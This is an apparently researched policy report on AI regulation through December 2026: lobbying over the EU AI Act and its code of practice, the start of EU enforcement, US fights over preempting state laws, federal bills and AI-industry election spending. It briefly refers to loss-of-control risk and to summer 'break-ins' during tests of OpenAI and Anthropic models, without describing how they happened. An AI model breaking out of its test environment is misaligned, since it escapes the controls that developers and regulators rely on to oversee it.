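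Both European start-ups were satisfied with the final Act. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called it "perfectly manageable," and Aleph Alpha's founder said it was "fine." They had reason to be satisfied, because GPT-4 was then the only model above the threshold, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral soon crossed the threshold too, with a model it released in July 2024.

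In February 2024 Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a €15 million investment in the company. Some members of the European Parliament asked whether Mistral had been lobbying as a front for Microsoft. People involved in the negotiations had noticed that the American companies lobbied less toward the end, while Mistral made similar arguments. This doesn't show that the companies coordinated, because Mistral had its own reasons to oppose the rules and Microsoft had little need to repeat arguments the French government was already making.

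### Who got the meetings?

Corporate Europe Observatory has published two figures for the share of senior Commission officials' 2023 meetings on AI that were with industry. The first, which the group usually gives as 86 percent, is based on 97 meetings, of which 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics or research institutes. The second, published in March 2024, is 78 percent, and the group gave no count for it.

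The group doesn't explain the difference, but the first count was almost certainly incomplete. It appeared before the year ended, and Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* presents it alongside another figure for "so far this year." For the share to fall to 78 percent by the end of December, a much smaller proportion of the meetings in the final weeks would have had to be with industry. About 30 more meetings, half of them with industry, would have been enough. The group may also have changed its categories, since the first figure covers "industry and trade associations" and the second "corporate interests." The 78 percent figure is the safer one for the whole year.

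Members of the Parliament met with a wider range of people. About two-thirds of the 277 meetings on AI they had reported by mid-October 2023 were with industry, up from 56 percent in 2019–2022.

Corporate Europe Observatory wants to restrict corporate lobbying, so it has a reason to stress these figures. But it counted meetings that officials had disclosed, and others can repeat the count. The group concludes that companies "captured" the process, but the number of meetings is not enough evidence for that. A publisher that wants stricter copyright rules would count as industry too, and companies may ask for more meetings than other groups do. The figures show that officials heard from industry far more often than from anyone else, but the Commission still defended binding rules for developers.

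### The Code of Practice

The Act sets out what developers must do but leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, wrote the code between the fall of 2024 and July 2025, and nearly 1,000 people and organizations took part. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* describes technology companies as fighting "tooth and nail" against rules on the most advanced models. The group's main complaint about the code was that model developers got their own workshops with the experts, while others mostly had to comment through an online platform. There was a case for consulting developers separately because they have to carry out the code, but other participants couldn't respond to what developers said in the workshops.

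The list of risks became shorter during drafting. The first draft named six systemic risks: cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, in March 2025, discrimination and automated research were no longer among the risks developers had to assess, and considering threats to fundamental rights had become optional. The final code kept the remaining four mandatory but also required developers to look for other systemic risks, including threats to public health and fundamental rights. It treats the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of risk rather than a risk in its own right.

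Weapons and loss of control stayed on the list of risks, although companies had often called catastrophic risks speculative, while discrimination, a present harm, was removed. This is evidence against industry having dictated the list. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had policies on weapons and cyberattacks, so covering those risks was less of a burden for them than covering discrimination would have been.

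The code also restored a role for outside evaluators, which the Act had left optional. The March 2025 draft called for outside assessments of a model's systemic risks. The final version requires independent evaluators to test the model, which is a narrower task. A developer can skip this if the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searches for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. Even with these exceptions, the code goes further than SB 53, which requires no outside evaluation.

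By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and many smaller companies had signed the code of practice. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and no major Chinese developer had signed. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act." Some of the code's details do go beyond the Act's wording, but Meta still had to comply with the Act. Developers that don't sign must show compliance in another way, and the Commission warned that it might ask them for more information.

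### Attempts to delay the rules

In July 2025, a month before the duties for model developers took effect, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause on the rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk uses. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied, "There is no grace period. There is no pause." Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had signed the letter, but within days the company agreed to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

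The companies later got most of what they wanted on high-risk uses. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU technology laws. As adopted, it postpones the rules for most high-risk systems to December 2027 and for those built into regulated products to August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It does not postpone the rules for general-purpose models. While the package was still being negotiated, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that the delay would not directly affect the Commission's powers over model developers.

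In 2023, companies asked the EU to regulate applications and leave models alone. By the summer of 2026, nearly the reverse had happened, with the rules for models in force and those for high-risk applications on hold.

The US government also pressed for weaker rules. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry." That April, the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the draft code. The final code was milder than the draft in places, but companies and European governments were also putting pressure on the drafters, so it is hard to say how much effect the American letter had.

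The pressure has continued. President Trump threatened tariffs after the EU fined Google in July 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The threat gives the Commission a reason to hesitate before it fines an American AI company, although the dispute was not about the AI Act. In October, EU technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said she would keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite American resistance (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

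### Has enforcement begun?

The duties for model developers have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or impose fines for another year (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). Enforcement began on August 2, 2026, and the risks the rules cover include loss of control (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

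The Commission's AI Office can now demand information, test models and order developers to reduce risks. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that is $600 million, or 600 times the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. Regnier said on September 11 that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (KIberblick, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

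The office has few staff for this work. In June 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, Agence Europe reported. The Commission then announced 38 more staff (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*). Lawfare cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff for general-purpose models alone by 2030.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. The requests covered security, safety and copyright, and developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions.

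OpenAI and Anthropic then faced questions about the summer's break-ins. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier report that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face incident under the Act, but a California official said the same incident did not have to be reported under SB 53. Both companies also voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which summarizes a Euronews report, states that the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

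As of December 6, 2026, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation or a fine. On December 4, Bloomberg had reported that the Commission was preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

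An investigation could fail because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the break-ins happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks, but some lawyers doubt that the Act covers them. In 2023 Microsoft had asked the EU to exempt foundation models that were not on the market. The exemption resembles that request, but the Parliament and the Council had both already included research exemptions in their own drafts, so the resemblance is weak evidence that Microsoft influenced the law. SB 53 may be stronger than the Act here, because it explicitly requires developers' safety plans to cover models that only their own staff use.

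The companies' defeat in 2023 has already made a practical difference, even if the Commission never fines anyone over the break-ins. Under the plan that France, Germany and Italy proposed, the AI Office might have had to accept whatever OpenAI and Anthropic chose to send. Because the duties are binding, it could reject their first answers and demand better ones.

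## Why has Congress neither overridden state laws nor passed its own?

Congress has passed no law on catastrophic risk from AI, so no US agency has powers over AI developers like those of the EU's AI Office. Congress has also failed several times to stop states from passing their own laws. Senate rules help explain both failures. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, and Republicans had 53 seats when this Congress began in January 2025. Neither a law that only overrides the states nor a strict safety law can therefore pass with one party's votes alone.

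### The case for one national rule

Supporters of preemption say developers can't reasonably follow a different set of rules in every state. When House members introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, one of its Democratic sponsors, Scott Peters, praised it for setting uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork," according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Supporters also argue that consistent standards support innovation, as the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* notes.

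SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 don't appear to conflict in the strict sense, where a developer can't obey one law without breaking another. A developer can comply with all three by following the strictest rule on each point. If it writes the detailed safety plan New York requires, it will also have described its "approach" for California. If it reports an ordinary incident to both states within 72 hours, it meets New York's deadline and is at least 12 days early for California's. Hiring an auditor for Illinois breaks no rule elsewhere.

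So far, states have largely copied each other's laws on frontier models, so the patchwork of differing rules that industry complains about is mostly a prediction. A developer must still file similar papers with several offices and pay lawyers to check small differences in wording. Suppose this costs $300,000 per state each year. A developer with $500 million in revenue would spend 0.18 percent of it to comply in three states and 3 percent to comply in all 50. The complaint about a patchwork is more accurate for AI laws on subjects such as hiring and insurance, where states have taken different approaches.

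The argument about small firms is also weak here, because the main duties in all three states fall on large developers. A national law could cover more newcomers than the state laws do. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, for example, applied its main duties to developers with over $50 million in revenue that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years. A start-up that earned $60 million and had spent $1.5 billion would have had to comply, but California and New York exempt it from their main duties.

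Some opponents also say that state laws on frontier models are unconstitutional. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts have inferred that states may not discriminate against that trade or burden it too heavily, even when Congress has not acted. Andreessen Horowitz has used this doctrine, called the dormant Commerce Clause, to argue against state AI laws.

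The most relevant precedent is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from farms that confined breeding pigs too tightly, although nearly all the pork Californians ate came from other states. The justices unanimously rejected the idea that a state law is almost always invalid if it controls business elsewhere in practice. A law can still fail if it favors local companies or if its burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits. SB 53 hardly favors local companies, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, and publishing a safety plan is a small burden. A challenger might do better against the rules on models that only a developer's own staff use, because a company could build and use those models entirely outside California. Congress doesn't need the constitutional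 argument, since it can override state laws whenever it has the votes.

Safety advocates reply that if Congress overrides state laws without setting a federal standard, developers will have no binding rules on catastrophic risk. The first attempt at preemption would have set no federal standard.

### The 2025 moratorium

In May 2025, House Republicans added a clause on AI to a large tax and spending bill. The clause would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years, and it included no federal safety rules. They chose a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority. The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican, later said she hadn't known about the AI clause and would have voted no, which would have defeated the bill.

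OpenAI, Google, Meta, IBM and Andreessen Horowitz had already asked the government for national rules that would limit state regulation. Altman told senators that month that he found it hard to imagine complying with 50 sets of regulations. In June the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to keep the moratorium, and NetChoice also supported it. Anthropic opposed it, and in the New York Times Amodei called a ten-year moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" and proposed a federal transparency standard instead. More than 100 organizations, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors also objected.

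Senate rules allow only budget matters in a budget bill, so Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband. States that wanted a share of a new $500 million fund would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried that the moratorium would block state laws that protect children and musicians. She negotiated a five-year version with Cruz, with exceptions for such laws, then withdrew her support about a day later. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

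The opposition was smaller than that count, because even Cruz voted for removal after the deal collapsed. But the companies still lost, although the White House supported them and the bill needed no Democratic votes. Their opponents included Republican governors and attorneys general, whom Republican senators could not easily dismiss as enemies of business.

That fall, House Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. President Trump called for a single federal standard. Members of both parties objected again, and in early December the leaders left preemption out of the bill.

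### Executive Order 14365

Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, in which he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, including on the ground that they regulate interstate commerce. He also told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with AI laws that the administration considered onerous. He asked for a legislative proposal that would override state laws but exempt those on child safety, data centers and states' own purchases of AI.

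An executive order can't cancel a state law, and a president can't freely add conditions to money that Congress has already approved. The Senate had dropped a similar condition five months earlier. The Justice Department created its task force in January 2026, and the administration threatened to sue states and wrote letters to discourage new laws. In February, for example, the White House told Utah legislators that it opposed a Republican member's AI transparency bill.

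The order did not stop the main frontier laws. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the order, and SB 53 took effect three weeks after the order. Illinois enacted SB 315 the following July, and California added its auditing laws in September. The threats may have discouraged legislators in other states, but that would be hard to detect.

### Preemption in exchange for federal duties

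Since preemption could not pass on its own, its supporters began offering federal safety duties in return. Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would back a bill overriding state laws, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Trahan agreed, and wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her.

On June 4, 2026, they released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use them. Large developers would have had to publish safety plans, report incidents and hire a licensed outside organization to check their compliance twice a year. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that fines could reach $1 million a day. A 30-day violation could therefore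 have brought fines of $30 million, compared with at most $1 million for a single violation of SB 53.

A document from Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the laws in California, New York and Illinois. That meant overriding them and replacing them with similar federal duties, which state attorneys general could still have enforced. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also concluded that the wording could preempt all three laws.

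Each side objected to the draft's concessions to the other. Brad Carson, president of ARI, called overriding state laws a "generational mistake," and his group ran advertisements in Trahan's home state, Massachusetts. Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control but thought it offered too little protection to justify preemption. NetChoice generally supported the effort but objected to an "aggressive auditing regime."

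The White House was skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that labor groups opposed the House draft bill. Many observers doubted that it would get out of committee or pass the House, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*.

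In July the sponsors turned the draft's safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, numbered H.R. 9925 according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill narrowed preemption to rules on how developers disclose, audit and report catastrophic risk, but it removed the three-year limit. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the preemption clause would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on these subjects and is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. States had already enacted all three, so courts might have had to decide whether an obligation in an existing law counted as new.

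The bill would also have let the Secretary of Commerce restrict a model's development, release or internal use for 45 days if the model appeared to pose an imminent catastrophic risk. No state has this power. To keep the restriction in place, the secretary would have had to make a written finding, and the order would then have lasted 90 days unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could have demanded a hearing at which the secretary had to justify the order, and then gone to court. Violations could have cost $10 million a day. Anthropic's draft bill would instead have required the government to persuade a judge before imposing a restriction.

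In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) welcomed the power to stop a model but objected to the timing of preemption. State rules would have ended immediately, while the market for outside evaluators would have taken years to develop. If the bill had become law in January 2027 and federal evaluations had started two years later, it would have blocked the audits Illinois was due to begin in January 2028, and developers would have faced neither those audits nor federal evaluations that year. ARI also complained that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations and let developers decide for themselves whether a risky model's benefits justified its release.

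OpenAI's June plan to replace the three state laws with federal rules had a similar problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the plan's most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits, rely on methods that don't yet exist. A bill could solve this by keeping the state laws in force until the federal system works.

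In September, Cruz, Senate majority leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar discussed a stronger version of the trade. Their bill would require developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks and would let the government block unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court. It would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not settled who would run the safety tests, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a summary of a Reuters report. Disagreements with Anthropic later put this bill on hold, according to the Punchbowl report mentioned earlier.

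| Proposal | State laws it would override | Duration | What it offered in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Most laws on AI | 10 years | No federal safety rules |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws specifically on developing AI models | 3 years | Safety plans, outside checks, incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers' disclosure, audit and reporting duties on catastrophic risk | No end date | Similar duties, plus emergency orders |
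| Senate talks, September 2026 | State AI laws; exact scope unpublished | Unpublished | Duty of care and power to block models |
| Revised FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI, November–December 2026 | No stronger state laws | None | Federal minimum that states can exceed |

The offers to defenders of state laws improved over time, but Congress also had ordinary reasons for doing little. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of those bills had reached the House floor. Senators of both parties told the Associated Press that month that no AI law was about to pass, according to *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). Rick Scott, a Republican, pointed to unfinished work on the budget and election security. Mark Warner, a Democrat, said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

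By then Amodei, Altman and Musk had all called for slower AI development, so the industry as a whole did not simply block a federal law. But companies had spent over a year asking Congress to override state laws, which was one reason safety advocates fought bills whose other provisions they partly liked.

### Why the December bills leave state laws alone

Republican support depended largely on preemption, and Trahan no longer offers it. She released a summary of her revised FRONTIER Act on November 19, in an announcement carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues report that Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking.

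Overriding the states had also become harder to defend. Illinois now had an audit requirement that a weak federal law could remove. After the summer's break-ins, the 20 organizations that signed the ARI letter to the Senate warned against trading strong state laws for weaker federal standards. They included the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the progressive consumer group Public Citizen. The SAFE AI draft's only Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, wants it to leave room for "Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own," according to Rep. Sara Jacobs's office. Democrats, who will control Congress from January, have less reason to accept a trade they disliked.

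The sponsors are writing mainly for the next Congress. Any bill that has not passed lapses when the current Congress ends on January 3, so they will have to reintroduce their proposals. They lose little by leaving out a concession now, though they may need to offer it later because Senate Republicans can still block a bill and Trump can veto it.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI draft |
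|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Requirement before release | No binding federal safety standard | Government approval | Meet government-set safety standards |
| Power to stop a model | Government can block dangerous models | Government can refuse approval | Commerce Secretary can block a release or issue an emergency order |
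| Limits on the pace of development | No | No | Yes |

The MONITOR Act and the text of the SAFE AI draft were only a few days old on December 6, so companies' earlier statements are the best available guide to how they will respond.

The FRONTIER Act should be the easiest for large developers to accept, because OpenAI and Amodei have both supported outside checks. Trade groups may still resist it, since NetChoice complained about audits in the June draft.

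The MONITOR Act is a harder test for OpenAI because Altman objected to government approval in 2025, but the company later asked for evaluations that a model must pass. These positions are compatible if OpenAI accepts a fixed evaluation but not an official's discretion to refuse approval.

Amodei's list of policies comes closest to the SAFE AI draft, but neither his list nor OpenAI's September request included the draft's liability for harm that models cause to third parties. How the companies respond to that provision may show how far their new support for regulation goes. Nvidia's chip sales give it a separate reason to resist the draft.

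### Oversight by the White House

While Congress negotiated, the administration built a largely voluntary system. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which lets developers submit new models for classified tests by the National Security Agency. If a model is capable enough, the developer can give the government exclusive access for up to 30 days before a wider release. That summer the administration also used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models offline.

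At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after a meeting with Trump. It calls for independent audits and "robust internal controls." In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. A task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, follows up on the commitment. It is called the SI Force because Trump ordered federal agencies that month to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence."

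On December 3, the task force and the companies agreed on the accord's first deadlines. By December 31, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding."

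These arrangements have some advantages over a law. The companies have to hire auditors within a month, whereas most of the SAFE AI draft would take effect 18 months after it passed, and Illinois's audits are more than a year away. Officials can also revise a pledge faster than Congress can amend a statute. And the government can pressure a company that refuses, as it did with Anthropic in the summer.

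But a company can meet the deadline by hiring an auditor on December 31, even if the audit runs until 2029. The six signatories also don't include Microsoft, Amazon, or the smaller developers that may reach the frontier later. Schiff argued in September that only legislation could require independent monitors at every company. The ARI letter similarly criticized voluntary transparency for reaching "only as far as tech companies will allow."

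The administration's stronger powers, such as export controls, let officials act quickly, but Congress did not design them for testing whether a model is safe. A licensing law could set criteria and give companies a right to appeal, which would protect companies from arbitrary decisions and the public from lenient ones. Without such a law, much depends on who is president, as Trump showed when he revoked Biden's order on safety testing.

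## What did the industry's election spending achieve?

In August 2025, less than two months after the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws, some of the industry's richest donors launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, to influence who sits in Congress. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. People who wanted stricter rules for AI soon set up a rival network.

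### The crypto model

Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a super PAC that cryptocurrency companies and investors, including Andreessen Horowitz, had funded for the 2024 elections. Fairshake supported likely winners in both parties and spent heavily against a few opponents. *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026) lists $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, $10 million against the Senate candidate Katie Porter and $2 million against Representative Jamaal Bowman, all of whom lost.

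The attacks were also meant for other politicians to see. An ordinary donation mostly gets the donor a politician's attention, as Astral Codex Ten's *Tech PACs Are Closing In On The Almonds* explains, but a threat to fund an opponent can work on politicians who never take the donor's money. The threat can also be cheap, since a group that frightens 50 politicians by spending $10 million against one other candidate has paid $200,000 for each of the 50.

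The AI and crypto campaigns shared staff as well as tactics, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*. Zac Moffatt, who runs Leading the Future with Josh Vlasto, co-founded Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm that was central to the crypto campaign.

### The two networks and Meta

The super PAC network Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and his co-founder Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among the largest donors. The network supports Democrats through one super PAC, Think Big, and Republicans through another, American Mission.

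The opposing network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and wants states to keep their authority over AI. Brad Carson, the president of ARI, is one of its leaders. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an investigation for The Intercept, Sledge (2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the donation on elections, but that Amodei personally gave the network $1 million. Anthropic's condition has a limited effect because the nonprofit can use the donation for other work and spend more of its remaining money on elections.

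Totals for congressional races leave out the industry's spending in the states. Meta pays for its own super PACs in Texas and California and jointly backs another with Google that works on California legislative races, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), a report from NPR. The tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026) had found $1.9 million in spending by Meta's committees by June 22. Leading the Future sent $3 million to a Florida committee in early 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

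Published spending totals differ in what they count. For example, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) counted only groups that favor the industry, while *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) combined AI and crypto groups.

| Total | Date | What it includes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $180 million | September 29, 2026 | Donations to industry-linked super PACs and nonprofits, spent or not | Campaign Legal Center |
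| $43.3 million | Early summer 2026 | AI super PACs' spending on congressional races | WYSU |
| $50.7 million | Whole primary season | Leading the Future and Public First only | Sledge |
| Over $29 million | October 30, 2026 | Pro-industry groups' direct spending on candidates, without nonprofits | Rouhandeh |
| $79 million | November 5, 2026 | All AI super PACs, on 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |
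| $250 million | November 4, 2026 | AI and crypto groups together | White |

The $79 million is the best figure for AI spending on Congress over the whole cycle. It is under a third of the combined total, and Elon Musk alone gave more than $400 million to political groups in these elections, according to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026).

Adding up each committee's income would count some money twice, because the networks move money among their own committees. Leading the Future, for example, transferred $20 million to its two affiliates in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The network also paid more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group says this breaks federal disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*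 (2026).

### The campaign against Alex Bores

In October 2025 Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who co-sponsored the RAISE Act, entered the Democratic primary in the state's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, to succeed Representative Jerry Nadler, who was retiring. The district is so heavily Democratic that the primary's winner was almost certain to win the seat.

In November, while Governor Hochul was deciding whether to sign the RAISE Act, Leading the Future promised to keep Bores out of Congress. It described this as payback for his bill, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*. An early advertisement warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation."

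News reports agree that Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, although he said it was over $10 million. Reports of his supporters' spending vary more. Stan reports that Public First spent about $15 million. Politico puts Public First's spending at roughly $12 million and the total for all the super PACs that backed Bores, including one funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, at more than $18 million. WYSU reports that AI and technology groups on both sides spent more than $29 million in total. By any of these counts, Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future.

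On June 23, 2026, Bores finished a close second to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, who won 39 percent of the vote. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, but unlike Bores, he supported a moratorium on new data centers. In his victory speech, Lasher told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

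Leading the Future had therefore spent $8 million to replace one supporter of AI regulation with another. Dean Ball, whom OpenAI had just hired, wrote that one could reasonably argue the group should have backed Bores. Public First didn't achieve its aim either, which was to show that a champion of AI safety could win with its help.

The race offers little evidence about whether the attacks worked. Lasher was the favorite, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave $10 million to support him. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, Nathan Calvin of Encode said Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and credited the backlash for his rise. But Bores also had more than $18 million in outside support, which would help any little-known candidate. Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress told Politico that such explanations were spin,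 which people need only when they don't succeed.

The campaign was an ambiguous warning to other legislators, because it showed that sponsoring an AI safety bill could bring $8 million in attacks but also more than twice as much in support. A legislator in a less famous district still couldn't be sure of getting any support. Someone familiar with Leading the Future's strategy told Politico that the group was unlikely to run another negative campaign on that scale. Carson called the result a "tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory," and said he would welcome another such fight.

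### Why a win rate misleads

According to CNBC, Leading the Future had backed 28 candidates in other primaries by the summer, of whom 25 had won, one had lost and two were still waiting for their primaries. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost. In a statement to Fox News, Moffatt cited Leading the Future's "recent success" as a reason to expand into more races.

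But a group can get such a record without changing any votes. Suppose it backs 50 candidates who each have a 98 percent chance of winning and ten who each have a 50 percent chance. It should expect 49 wins from the favorites and five from the others, a 90 percent success rate, even if nobody sees its advertisements. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that in most races AI groups supported incumbents, who usually win. After the first primaries, Irwin wrote in *What the first AI elections tell us* that Leading the Future was claiming credit for candidates who were certain to win, while Public First was spending where its money might affect the result.

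Fairshake, a crypto group, told a newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races in 2026, about 92 percent. But according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026), Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favorites and only ten of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million the group spent supported losing candidates.

Safe seats can still matter in a primary, which may be the only real contest. Most of the AI networks' primary money went to uncertain races, largely because of New York's 12th district. In the general election they mostly avoided such races. In late October, Sledge found that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, or about $3 million if their direct spending by then was around $60 million.

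Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Observers told Sledge that the super PACs had realized how unpopular AI was. The groups may also have wanted to stay on good terms with both parties, which is hard while helping one of them win control of Congress.

### The November results

The table shows the competitive races with AI money that White listed as decided on November 4. It leaves out crypto spending. White counts a race as competitive if forecasters rated it a toss-up or leaning toward one party.

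| Race | AI group and spending | Candidate it helped | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, nearly $4.1 million | Darline Graham (R) | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, just over $1 million | Mike Rogers (R) | Lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 | Susan Collins (R) | Lost |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $171,000 | Ashley Hinson (R) | Lost |
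| Kansas Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $81,000 | Roger Marshall (R) | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd district | Public First, $960,000 in the primary | Rhett Marques (R) | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st district | Leading the Future, $509,000 in the primary | Laurie Buckhout (R) | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st district | Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 | Don Davis (D) | Won |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $263,000 in the primary | Pete Ricketts (R) | Won |
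| Colorado 8th district | Public First, $600,000 | Manny Rutinel (D) | Won |

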